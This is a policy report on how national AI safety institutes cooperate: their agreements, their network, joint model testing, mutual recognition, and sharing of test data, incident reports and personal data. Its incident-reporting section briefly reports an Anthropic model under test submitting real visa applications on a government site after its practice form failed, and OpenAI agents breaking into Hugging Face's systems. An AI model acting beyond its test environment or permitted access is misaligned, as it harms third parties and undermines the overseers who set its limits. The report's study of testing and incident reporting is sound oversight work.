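Trade agreements rarely cover the testing of AI models, which governments have mostly left to their AI safety institutes. The institutes began making agreements with one another in April 2024 and formed a network of ten members that November. The network may have grown out of the earlier agreements, but the order of events alone does not show that it did.

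### From one pair to a network

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, the month of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, which the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarizes. The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models and to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also intended to explore staff exchanges and to share information, subject to national laws and contracts. The two governments said they would seek similar collaborations with other countries.

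Britain made its next agreement with Canada, on 20 May 2024, while Canada was still working out the details of its own institute. Under the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), Britain's institute would share its priority access to a national computing facility for joint research, and both governments would arrange secondments. They also backed an international network of institutes. A day later, at a summit in Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They declared a "shared ambition" to develop such a network and said they would try to make their technical methods more interoperable. They set no deadline, budget or rules for membership.

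Singapore then made two agreements two weeks apart. MDDI's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024), an announcement by Singapore's digital ministry, lists four areas of work with Britain: safety research, global norms, information sharing and the joint development of testing frameworks. The second agreement, on 20 November, formalised Singapore's cooperation with the EU, according to MDDI's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024).

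The network began work that same month, at a meeting the American institute convened in San Francisco. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but did not join the network, and Kenya joined without having signed the statement.

### Promises and results

Descriptions of these agreements often go further than the agreements themselves. Britain's institute, AISI, announced that its agreement with the American institute would let the two "share model access and enable expert talent transfers". The British government's summary of the memorandum does not mention access to models, and according to the summary, the institutes committed only to explore exchanges. The ITU describes a pledge to share evaluation datasets for frontier models and to hold joint red-team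 exercises, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but the summary includes neither. The ITU also dates Canada's agreement with Britain to June 2025, although the two countries' first agreement came seven weeks after the American memorandum.

| Subject | What governments promised in 2024 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Joint tests | US–UK: at least one, on a public model | The two institutes tested at least two models before release |
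| Staff exchanges | US–UK: explore them; UK–Canada: put measures in place | Still an aim in the US–UK text of 2025; something to explore in the UK–Canada text of 2026 |
| Common methods | A shared or interoperable approach in nearly every text | Joint guidance in 2026; several institutes use the same British software |
| Computing capacity | UK–Canada: share it | No mention in the 2026 renewal |
| Further agreements | US–UK: seek them with other countries | Britain made them with Canada, Singapore and Norway |

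The American and British institutes did more joint testing than they had promised. In November and December 2024, they published results from their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Staff exchanges seem to have made the least progress. Britain and Canada wrote in 2024 that they "will put measures in place" for secondments, but in 2026 they were only "exploring" exchanges. The weaker wording is indirect evidence of limited progress. Governments don't usually offer to explore something they already do routinely, but some staff may have moved without an announcement.

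Common methods have advanced furthest, partly because they require little formal agreement. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several national institutes use Inspect, AISI's testing software. Inspect is open source, so an institute can use it without signing anything.

### Whether the pairs produced the network

The network could have grown out of the bilateral deals, since the ITU reports that other countries adopted the US–UK model. Some evidence supports this. The American and British governments intended from the start to build links among other countries, and Britain and Canada backed a network a day before the leaders in Seoul did. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wrote that the Seoul statement "builds on existing bilateral agreements" as well as on measures governments had taken since Bletchley.

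The summits are a stronger explanation, because they could have produced both the deals and the network. In April 2024, the British technology secretary told Parliament that the memorandum with the United States would help the institutes "follow through on commitments made at the AI Safety Summit" (UK Parliament, 2024). Britain and Canada likewise said that their partnership built on the Bletchley Declaration. In Seoul, the leaders traced their statement to Bletchley and mentioned no bilateral agreement. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* calls the institutes themselves the most concrete outcome of the summit process up to late 2024.

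The timing also weakens the case that bilateral deals led to the network. The main deals between institutes before Seoul linked the United States with Britain and the EU, and Britain with Canada, which left out seven of the eleven signatories of the Seoul statement. Officials must have been negotiating that statement for weeks, so the Canadian deal came too late to have inspired it, and they probably prepared the two together. Singapore's deals came after Seoul, and MDDI describes the one with Britain as aligned with the network's objectives. In that case, plans for the network shaped the bilateral deal.

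Singapore's arrangement with the EU is a useful test of whether other agreements copied Britain's, because Britain was not a party to it. It closely resembles the British agreements, covering information exchange, joint testing, benchmarks, standards and research, according to Connected Automated Driving's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024). But the Seoul statement, which both Singapore and the EU had signed six months earlier, already listed most of these activities, and Singapore had just finished negotiating with Britain. The similarity could have come from the summit text, from Singapore's own drafts or from both.

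The institutes would probably have formed a network even if Britain and the United States had never signed their memorandum, since the summits gave governments a reason to found institutes and an occasion to announce cooperation between them. The memorandum may still have helped by giving negotiators tested language and showing that two institutes could work together. Early drafts of the Seoul statement, or accounts from the people who wrote it, would be better evidence of the memorandum's influence than the public texts.

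The network also includes a narrower range of countries than the summits did. China signed the Bletchley Declaration and attended the Seoul summit, but did not sign the Seoul Declaration, which included the statement on institutes as an annex. Brookings suggests that China may have been reluctant to endorse what it saw as a Western-centred approach. The network has more members than the first bilateral deal, but it does not include China, the most important rival power at the summits.

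### New American priorities

In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new mission was to improve the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards. The United States stayed in the network but gave different reasons for taking part. CAISI participates to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) from NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI.

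That December, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's priorities and the pace of AI development. The United States was not alone in moving away from the word "Safety", since Britain had replaced it with "Security" in its own institute's name earlier in 2025. But the new title suited American policy and may have made it easier for CAISI to stay. It also suggests a narrower task, since institutes can agree on how to measure a dangerous ability without agreeing on how much of it is acceptable.

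The change is visible in the bilateral relationship too. On 18 September 2025, Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The White House's text, *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, lists eight items on AI. Under the last, the two countries' institutes are to work towards best practices in measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models and exchange talent. The item does not promise a joint test or repeat the earlier intention to make similar agreements with other countries. Another item promotes exports of American and British chips, data centres and models.

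The deal would also take effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, and the United States suspended it in December 2025. American officials were frustrated by British rules on food and industrial goods, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) also lists disputes over digital taxes and online safety rules. Talks restarted in February 2026, but the revival was only partial by late October, and the two governments still disagreed over online safety and Britain's 2 percent tax on the revenues of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces.

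The memorandum leaves existing agreements unaffected, so its suspension did not by itself end the institutes' 2024 partnership. The suspension does weaken Kushe and Mugdha's case for putting AI rules into trade agreements, because these disputes held up a memorandum that covered frontier model testing, although none of them were about testing.

A more direct problem arose in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies".

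The hold lasted 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Anthropic had already added to the uncertainty by declining to submit another model within the previous month, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (2026). AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, and the 2024 memorandum gave it no right of access that it could invoke against Washington or a developer.

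### What mutual recognition would take

Before two governments could recognise each other's evaluations, they would have to settle several things, roughly in this order:

1. **Purpose.** A government can waive a second test only if it would otherwise require one. AISI cannot require a company to submit a model, so Britain has no compulsory test that a Canadian result could replace.
2. **Object.** Both sides must mean the same version of the same system. A model without its safeguards may behave very differently from the finished product.
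3. **Method.** The institutes need the same tasks, or comparable ones, and common rules on the tools a model may use, the number of attempts it gets and how testers score them.
4. **Threshold.** They must agree which result counts as too dangerous, and how much statistical uncertainty they will tolerate.
5. **Competence.** Each government needs grounds to trust the other's testers. Both institutes could test the same model separately and compare results, or an independent body could accredit them.
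6. **Evidence.** The accepting government must see enough of the test to judge it, including some details that would be dangerous to publish.
7. **Acceptance.** Finally, the authorities that use the results must promise to accept them, and decide when a result expires and when either side may refuse it.

Small differences in testing method can reverse a result. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt. An institute that allows one attempt per task will record a success rate of about 20 percent, while one that allows ten attempts and counts any success will record about 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). With a threshold of 50 percent, the first institute would find the model acceptable and the second would not, although both tested it competently.

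Agreeing to use ten attempts would remove that discrepancy but would not set the threshold. To set it, governments would have to decide how much risk they accept, which is a political choice as well as a technical one. Brookings argued in 2024 that a network of institutes would need agreed risk thresholds and testing standards to improve safety.

No two institutes have announced that they will accept each other's results in place of their own. Britain and Canada have come closest to making recognition an aim. On 13 October 2026, they announced a partnership that combines Canadian strength in research with British expertise in testing. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) provides for regular exchanges on the capabilities and risks of frontier models, and for sharing sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The two governments will also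 collaborate on "interoperable standards to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices".

This wording could support quite different policies. Canada might one day accept a British certificate that a company protects its models from theft, or the two governments might publish compatible advice that companies recognise as good practice. Either policy would concern security practices, such as how a developer controls access to a model, which do not establish what the model can do. The governments named no authority that would grant recognition and set no date. On evaluations, they agreed only to explore "coordinated" activities. The partnership is therefore mostly relevant to the third step, though its information sharing gives some help with the sixth.

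A British scheme to certify private AI testers could help ensure that they are competent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set requirements for firms that evaluate AI in critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. They intend this mainly to support British companies and public purchasing. But if another country trusted the requirements, it could accept the certificates more easily than it could assess every British testing firm itself.

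There is also a good argument for waiting before adopting mutual recognition. When two institutes test the same model separately, one may find a danger that the other missed. Mutual recognition saves money by eliminating the second test, and AISI says its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. If Britain had relied on American results during the hold of September 2026, it would not have needed early access to the models, but it would have depended entirely on the government that was restricting its access. For now, it seems safer to share methods and continue repeating the most important tests.

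### The network's output and authority

In July 2026, the network still had the ten members it launched with. India has not joined, although members planned discussions at its AI summit in February 2026. That month, the members published a joint text setting out key practices and open questions for automated evaluations, in which software runs the tests and scores most of the answers.

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the first full guidance document came out in July, after a meeting in Seoul. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer. It covers how to choose a benchmark for a stated purpose, make results comparable, keep logs and find errors. It also covers capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model that fails because the tester gave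 it poor tools or instructions may look safer than it is.

Members have run joint tests and published their own papers on related questions. Singapore's institute examined how to test a whole AI system in realistic conditions, not only the underlying model. France's institute advised evaluators with limited time to start by asking which decision their results could change. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, while withholding material such as datasets on biological weapons or methods for bypassing safeguards. That exception is sensible, but it matters for mutual recognition because a foreign government would most want to check the evidence on those dangers.

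The July guidance builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, a US document, and NIST had earlier noted that the network's February consensus reflected much of CAISI's work. This is good evidence that the network used CAISI's work, but that work, like Inspect, came from a single national institute. Neither case shows that a bilateral agreement was necessary.

Critics can reasonably object that the network has no authority. Its guidance is voluntary and sets no threshold at which a developer should delay a release. Most of its members are not regulators. The EU's AI Office does oversee the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, but other members have no duty to follow the Office's decisions. The network also had no power to prevent the hold of September 2026, in which one member restricted the access of another, the network's coordinator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see AISI as a potential "honest broker"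 because it belongs to neither AI superpower, but that role is harder to fill while most of the models it wants to test come from one of them.

How serious this weakness is depends on what governments want from the network. Agreeing on common test methods is largely a coordination problem, so voluntary guidance may be enough. Demanding binding powers might also have driven away the United States, whose contributions have shaped much of the guidance. But voluntary guidance is unlikely to be enough to limit dangerous models, because that is closer to a defection problem.

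The network could influence the wider system without acquiring such powers. China is unlikely to join a group in which the United States aims to counter authoritarian influence, but Chinese evaluators can still use the guidance, as can the UN's Scientific Panel. The members next plan to agree on methods for testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

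## Sharing test data, incident reports and personal data across borders

Governments that agree on how to test AI models still have to decide what to share with one another. In AI agreements, "data sharing" can mean sharing test sets and results, incident and threat reports, access to models, or personal and research data. These are held by different parties and face different obstacles to being shared across borders, so an agreement may be easy to extend to more countries for one type and very difficult for another.

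| What states share | Who holds it | What blocks the transfer | Does sharing widen from two parties to many? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets and results | AI safety institutes, universities, benchmark makers | Dangerous content; developers may train on the test items | Easily for methods and results on public models, with difficulty for secret test items |
| Incident and threat reports | Developers, victims, security agencies | Trade secrets, unrepaired weaknesses, intelligence rules | Fairly easily for summaries, rarely for detailed reports |
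| Access to models | Developers | Contracts, trade secrets, fear of theft, objections from the home government | Hardly at all before release, easily once anyone can download the model |
| Personal and research data | Companies, hospitals, universities, public bodies | Privacy law, fear of foreign surveillance | Slowly, through separate legal decisions or a common certificate |

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes sorting such information by two questions: whether it includes trade secrets, and whether a leak could make AI systems more capable or harm national security. If both answers are no, as with evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of an AI incident, the British and American institutes should share the information with the whole network of institutes by default. If an answer is unclear, as with detailed test methods, they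 should decide case by case. If either answer is clearly yes, as with access to unreleased models, they should withhold the information from the network for now, though they might still share it with a trusted ally. Under this scheme, the information that most needs a bilateral agreement is also the least suited to sharing more widely.

### The joint tests

The institutes have gone furthest in sharing test sets and results. They ran four joint exercises mainly to compare their methods rather than to judge the models.

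| Exercise | Institutes | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, knowledge questions in 14 languages |
| Languages, February 2025 | Nine network members | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | More than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages; a separate set of cyber tasks |
| Agents, July 2025 | Nine network members | Two for fraud and data leaks, two for cyber tasks | 156 tasks in each of nine languages; 119 cyber tasks |
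| Data leaks, June 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Three unnamed agents | 12 routine office and personal tasks, ten runs each |

In the pilot, the three institutes gave Llama the same set of school maths problems and got different scores. Singapore first recorded 89.9 percent correct, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The British and American institutes estimated their own sampling errors at only 0.6 and 0.5 points. The institutes could not have found the cause from final scores alone. They exchanged code and output logs and found that their software extracted answers differently and set different limits on the length of the model's text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

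The scores on the reading test differed for another reason. The American institute told the model to reason step by step and spent more time improving its instructions. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 there, compared with 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. The institutes had measured how well the model performs with different amounts of help, and none of them had made a mistake. They would have to agree on the purpose of the test before choosing among the results.

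In the language exercise, differences in human judgement could also affect the results. Singapore ran the prompts, and institutes with speakers of each language graded the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders found 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English. Another AI model also graded the answers, and it disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers, 15.0 percent of the Telugu ones and 8.3 percent of the French ones.

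Japan's more detailed figures are more worrying than those averages. In one set of 400 answers to Japanese prompts, people judged 81 unacceptable. The automated grader accepted 40 of those 81 and never rejected an answer that people had accepted. An institute that used only the automated grader would have thought the model safer than the human graders did.

Human graders also disagreed with one another. A French and an English grader read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French grader thought the details would help an offender. Canada's institute noted that some prompts about copyright made no sense under Canadian law, because T. S. Eliot's poems are already out of copyright there. The same answer can pass in one country and fail in another without either institute making a mistake. This limits how far mutual recognition of test results could go for harms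 that national law defines.

For the cyber tasks in February 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed on prompts in advance and used Britain's Inspect software. This common format made the results quicker to review than those of the pilot, according to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

Agents were harder to test than chatbots. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, found that one of two agents behaved safely in about 46 percent of the fraud and data-leak tasks and the other in about 23 percent. Automated grades differed from human grades in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the grader and the language. Translators had to decide which parts of the program code to translate, and inconsistent choices sometimes made the agents'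 tools fail. Each result came from a single run, and 2 percentage points amounted to about three tasks.

In the cyber strand of the same exercise, testers from Britain, the EU and Australia changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the models' success most. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect. More randomness in the output reduced the success of only one of the two models. Small differences in method don't always matter, but institutes can't easily tell in advance which ones will.

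The bilateral exercise between Singapore and South Korea was the strictest check on whether two governments would get the same result. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as onboarding new employees without sending them their predecessors' passwords. Both countries used the same scenarios, models, criteria and automated grader, but each built its own testing software. On Singapore's six scenarios, one agent was fully correct and fully safe in 58.3 percent of Singapore's runs and 35.0 percent of South Korea's.

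That gap came from correctness, since the agent handled data safely in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of South Korea's 60. A government would therefore have got nearly the same answer from both institutes about whether this agent leaked data, but different answers about whether it could do the job. In the other five comparisons of an agent on one country's scenarios, the two institutes' combined scores differed by less than 5 points.

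Similar safety scores can also hide differences in how much was tested. When another agent worked on South Korea's scenarios, 2.5 percent of the safety criteria in Singapore's runs and 19.1 percent in South Korea's went untested because the agent never took the risky step. An agent that fails early has fewer chances to leak anything, so institutes need to exchange the number of untested criteria along with the safety score.

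### What pooling results can add

Institutes that use the same protocol can combine their results to estimate a model's failure rate more precisely. The standard error, which is how far an estimate typically falls from the true rate, is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the failure rate and n is the number of independent test items. If the true failure rate is 10 percent, an institute with 200 items has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/200), or about 2.1 percentage points. Its estimate will fall between about 5.8 and 14.2 percent in 19 cases out of 20. If three institutes pool results from 200 different items each, the 600 items lower the standard error to about 1.2 points and narrow the range to between about 7.6 and 12.4 percent.

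Each additional institute adds less than the one before. The second lowers the standard error from 2.1 to 1.5 points, but the tenth lowers it only from 0.71 to 0.67. The statistical argument for sharing is much stronger for a second member than for a tenth, unless the newcomer brings something the others lack, such as a language. Canada's institute supplied the Telugu work in February 2025, with a single native speaker grading the answers, so an Indian institute could have added a great deal.

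Differences between the institutes' protocols can cancel the gain from pooling. Suppose each institute's method typically shifts its result by 3 points in either direction, independently of the others. The error of the pooled result is then √((3² + 2.1²)/3), or about 2.1 points instead of 1.2. The pooled estimate from 600 items is only as precise as a single institute's 200-item estimate would be without the shift. A 3-point shift is modest compared with the 6.5-point gap between Singapore and the United States in the pilot before they corrected it. If all the institutes make the same mistake, such as trusting a lenient automated grader, pooling doesn't reduce the resulting error at all.

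The test items must also differ from one another, because repeating 200 tasks three times is not equivalent to testing 600 tasks. In the cyber strand of the agent exercise, each model attempted every task ten times, and attempts beyond the fifth did little to reduce the uncertainty.

Reporting the uncertainty in test scores would at least stop governments from reading too much into small differences. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 74 to 89 percent, so another model that scores 87 may not be any better.

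### Leaked test items and access to models

When institutes pool test items, more people see them, and a test becomes less useful once developers can train on its contents, because a model that has seen the questions may score well without being safer. ISED recommends withholding a large part of each test set, because developers can use published items to generate similar training material. It would let carefully vetted recipients see dangerous items, such as questions about making weapons, but would give the public only a description of how the evaluators built and checked the test.

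The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each one has an independent 2 percent chance of leaking a test set in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 4 percent with two recipients and 18 percent with ten. One leak to a developer could spoil the test for every institute that uses it. This helps to explain why the November 2026 *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) promises a public repository only for non-sensitive findings.

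An institute can also run a test for others without handing over the test questions. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme in which some organisations supply data and others supply models. The programme publishes how the models perform and is designed to keep the test data out of their training sets, according to ANSI (2026), an American standards organisation. This arrangement could be easier to extend to new participants, since each has to trust only the host. But foreign governments might hesitate to give their most sensitive questions to an American agency, especially after Washington put a temporary hold on British access to new models in September 2026.

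Access to an unreleased model is harder to share because the model belongs to its developer. Before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the American and British institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" on it and shared the results, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). A third institute would still have needed Anthropic's permission to test the model.

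Developers have good reason to refuse, since a leak could help a competitor or a hostile state. Thurnherr warns that if an institute shares trade secrets too widely, companies may stop volunteering information to it. The joint exercises mostly avoided this problem by testing models that anyone could download or that developers already offered online. The success of these exercises is therefore weak evidence that a large network could share access to frontier models before release.

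### A common format for incident reports

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The model had failed to load a practice version of an American government form, so it found the real form on a State Department website. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The White House then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and its AI task force put an official in charge of designing a reporting process.

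A national process does not ensure that other countries learn of an incident, and governments differ over which incidents companies must report. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation. Two governments comparing only their own records could have disagreed about whether to count the breach as an incident.

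The OECD has designed a common format to make incident reports comparable. Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, while each country decides how to respond under its own law. Seven of the criteria are mandatory, including a description of the incident. The OECD began with 88 possible criteria, drawn from its own system for classifying AI, two collections of AI incidents and its portal on product recalls. After feedback from policymakers and experts, it kept those that proved most relevant and frequent.

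Because the reporting format leaves legal responses to each country, it should spread more easily than a shared law on AI harm. Two governments could combine their records without agreeing on which companies to punish. Like a common test method, the format becomes more useful with each new user. However, it doesn't oblige anyone to submit a report, and governments using the same form could still choose quite different sets of incidents to record.

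The OECD's incident monitor draws on news stories, which are an imperfect measure of how often incidents occur. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (OECD, 2026) sorts these stories into 14 themes and tracks which themes receive more or less coverage. A rise in stories about deepfakes could mean more deepfakes or more interest from journalists. Near misses inside companies rarely make the news, although they may be the most useful warnings of a serious accident.

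Governments still have to decide who reports, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can remain anonymous and what happens after a report. These are among the seven choices listed in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries. The choices affect how well countries can be compared in a common database. If one country fines companies for what they report and another promises confidentiality, the second will probably receive more reports of near misses and so look more dangerous.

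In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary international pilot for reporting AI failures and near misses. It would begin with shared incident categories and secure reporting. Finland and Norway said experts would discuss it but set no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Starting with categories is sensible because governments can agree on them without revealing anything secret. A wide group could then learn that an agent had escaped from a test environment, while only the developer and a few governments knew the details of how.

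### Originator control

Detailed threat reports are more likely to travel through intelligence channels. The Cabinet Office's announcement of the British–Canadian partnership of October 2026 refers to "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The announcement doesn't set out handling rules, but intelligence partners normally apply originator control, under which a state needs the supplier's consent before passing information on.

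Suppose British testers discover how a frontier model could help someone disable a power grid. Britain can send Canada the full method because originator control bars Canada from publishing it or forwarding it to a third government. Canada can then check its own grid for the same weakness. Without this rule, Britain might remove the details Canada needs or send nothing.

The same rule makes sharing hard to extend. Canada would need Britain's consent to use British information to warn Kenya, which belongs to the network of institutes but not to the Five Eyes. A report that combined British, American and Australian information would need consent from all three countries. If each state independently agreed to 80 percent of such requests, Canada could pass on about 51 percent of the reports that drew on three states, but only 11 percent of those that drew on ten. A larger group may therefore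 be able to release less information to outsiders, even if it collects more.

The Five Eyes grew from a bilateral agreement that the United States and Britain made in 1946 to share signals intelligence. Canada, Australia and New Zealand became full partners over the following decade, but they were never complete outsiders, because the original text excluded the British dominions from its definition of third parties. No other state has become a full member since. Extending the agreement depended on a degree of trust that most members of an AI network don't have.

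States can partly get around originator control by writing a less detailed version for release. In June 2026, the Five Eyes cyber security partnership publicly urged organisations to act on fast-changing cyber risks from AI. A public warning like this can reach every government, but it leaves out the evidence outsiders would need to check it, which makes it less useful to the UN's Scientific Panel.

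### Two legal models for personal data

Safety tests do not always need much personal data. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes, for example, relied mainly on simulated services and customised data. But an incident report may contain a user's conversations with a chatbot, and research on how AI affects patients or children may need real people's records. Data-flow clauses in trade agreements usually allow exceptions for privacy, so governments still need a way to decide when another country's privacy protection is good enough.

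The EU approves the free transfer of personal data one partner at a time. In an adequacy decision, the European Commission declares that a country protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. Before deciding, the Commission examines the country's privacy law, its regulator, its courts and its government's access to data, then consults European privacy regulators and seeks the member states' approval. Once the decision is in force, companies can send personal data to that country without special safeguards. The Commission must review the decision periodically and can withdraw it.

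At the end of 2025, EU adequacy decisions covered 15 countries and territories, including Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Argentina and Israel. For the United States, they covered only companies that had joined a special scheme. Brazil followed in January 2026 and recognised the EU's protection in return. No African country was on the list yet. Each decision connects a country only to the EU, so Japan's and South Korea's decisions do not by themselves let data move between those two countries. The system spreads European rules mainly because countries change their own laws or practices to qualify. Japan, for instance, adopted extra rules for data from Europe.

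The American arrangement is the most vulnerable to legal challenge. The EU's Court of Justice struck down its two predecessors, in 2015 and 2020, mainly because American intelligence agencies could obtain Europeans' data without adequate limits or remedies. Both cases involved the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The Commission approved the present arrangement in 2023. In September 2025, the EU's General Court rejected a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, who then appealed. The General Court considered only the situation in 2023. Since then, the Trump administration has removed members of an American privacy oversight board, which gives critics another argument against the arrangement.

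The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum runs a certification scheme that governments can join. A company asks an approved certifier to check its privacy practices against a common set of requirements, which participating governments agree to enforce. The scheme began within APEC in 2011. In 2022, seven APEC economies set up the separate forum so that economies outside APEC could join.

When the forum launched its own certificates in June 2025, it had nine members: Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. The United Kingdom, Bermuda, Mauritius and Dubai's international financial centre were associates, with fewer rights and duties than members. All nine members also belonged to APEC, so opening the scheme to the world had brought in associates from outside the region but not yet any full members.

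The forum has avoided the court defeats that the EU–US arrangements suffered, partly because its certificates have less legal force. They govern companies' behaviour and do not limit what intelligence agencies may collect. They also don't override national privacy law, and the EU doesn't accept them as proof of adequate protection. Japan's extra rules prevent companies from relying on the older APEC certificates to send European data on to another country. As in the choice between a deep agreement and a broad one, adequacy decisions demand more of each country and are slow to extend, while the certificates are easier to adopt but settle fewer legal questions.

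Neither model fully resolves concerns about surveillance in AI safety work. If a developer reports a suspected cyberattack, the report may include the conversations of someone who turns out to be innocent. Once the report has passed through an intelligence channel, that person may never learn which foreign agencies received it. Developers could remove names and report patterns of misuse instead of whole conversations, but investigators might then miss a detail that connects two attacks.

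### Unequal gains

The states that supply data may not benefit most from it. Kenya's institute translated and graded Kiswahili material for the joint tests and wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise. In the language exercise, the two models' Kiswahili results differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. These results can help Kenyans choose between models, but only the developers, who are based elsewhere, can fix the weaker safeguards. The organisers put the prompts from the language exercise online, so developers can use them for training without paying the institutes that translated them.

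Kenya also benefited from the exchange, gaining experience in testing agents and access to software that would have been expensive to build alone. Speakers of Kiswahili benefit too if developers train on the published prompts and the models become safer, even though this spoils the prompts as a test. But such benefits are uncertain, and a government that expects to supply data while others profit from it has little reason to join. Developing and industrialised countries have had a similar dispute over the profits from plant genes. A wider agreement could reduce the imbalance by giving data suppliers computing time, early access to results and a say in who may use their data.

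## Regional agreements in Asia, Europe and Africa

A government that supplies data or translators to foreign AI developers has little bargaining power alone and may get better terms by acting with its neighbours. Southeast Asian, European and African governments have regional texts on AI that differ widely in legal force. ASEAN's members signed a binding digital agreement in November 2026, and the Council of Europe has a binding treaty, but neither was in force at the start of December 2026. Too few states had ratified the Council of Europe treaty. The African Union has a strategy that creates no legal duties.

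### Southeast Asia: a voluntary guide and a binding agreement

ASEAN's digital ministers published the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024. It offers voluntary guidance to organisations that develop or use AI outside the military. It sets out seven principles, such as transparency and fairness, and a procedure for applying them. An organisation first estimates how likely a system is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, then chooses a level of human control. For example, an online shop might let a system recommend products unsupervised, while a hospital would have a doctor confirm each diagnosis. In January 2025, the ministers added a supplement on generative AI, with advice on testing, incident reporting and labelling the origin of content.

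Governments could agree on the ASEAN guide easily because it required nothing of them. ASEAN officials asked companies including Google, IBM and Meta to comment on a draft. Much of the guide's procedure comes from a framework that Singapore first issued in 2019, so this is a fairly clear case of a regional body adopting one member's method. It doesn't show that a small agreement grew into a larger one, because the method came from a single state. The network of AI safety institutes also used guidance from a single state, the United States.

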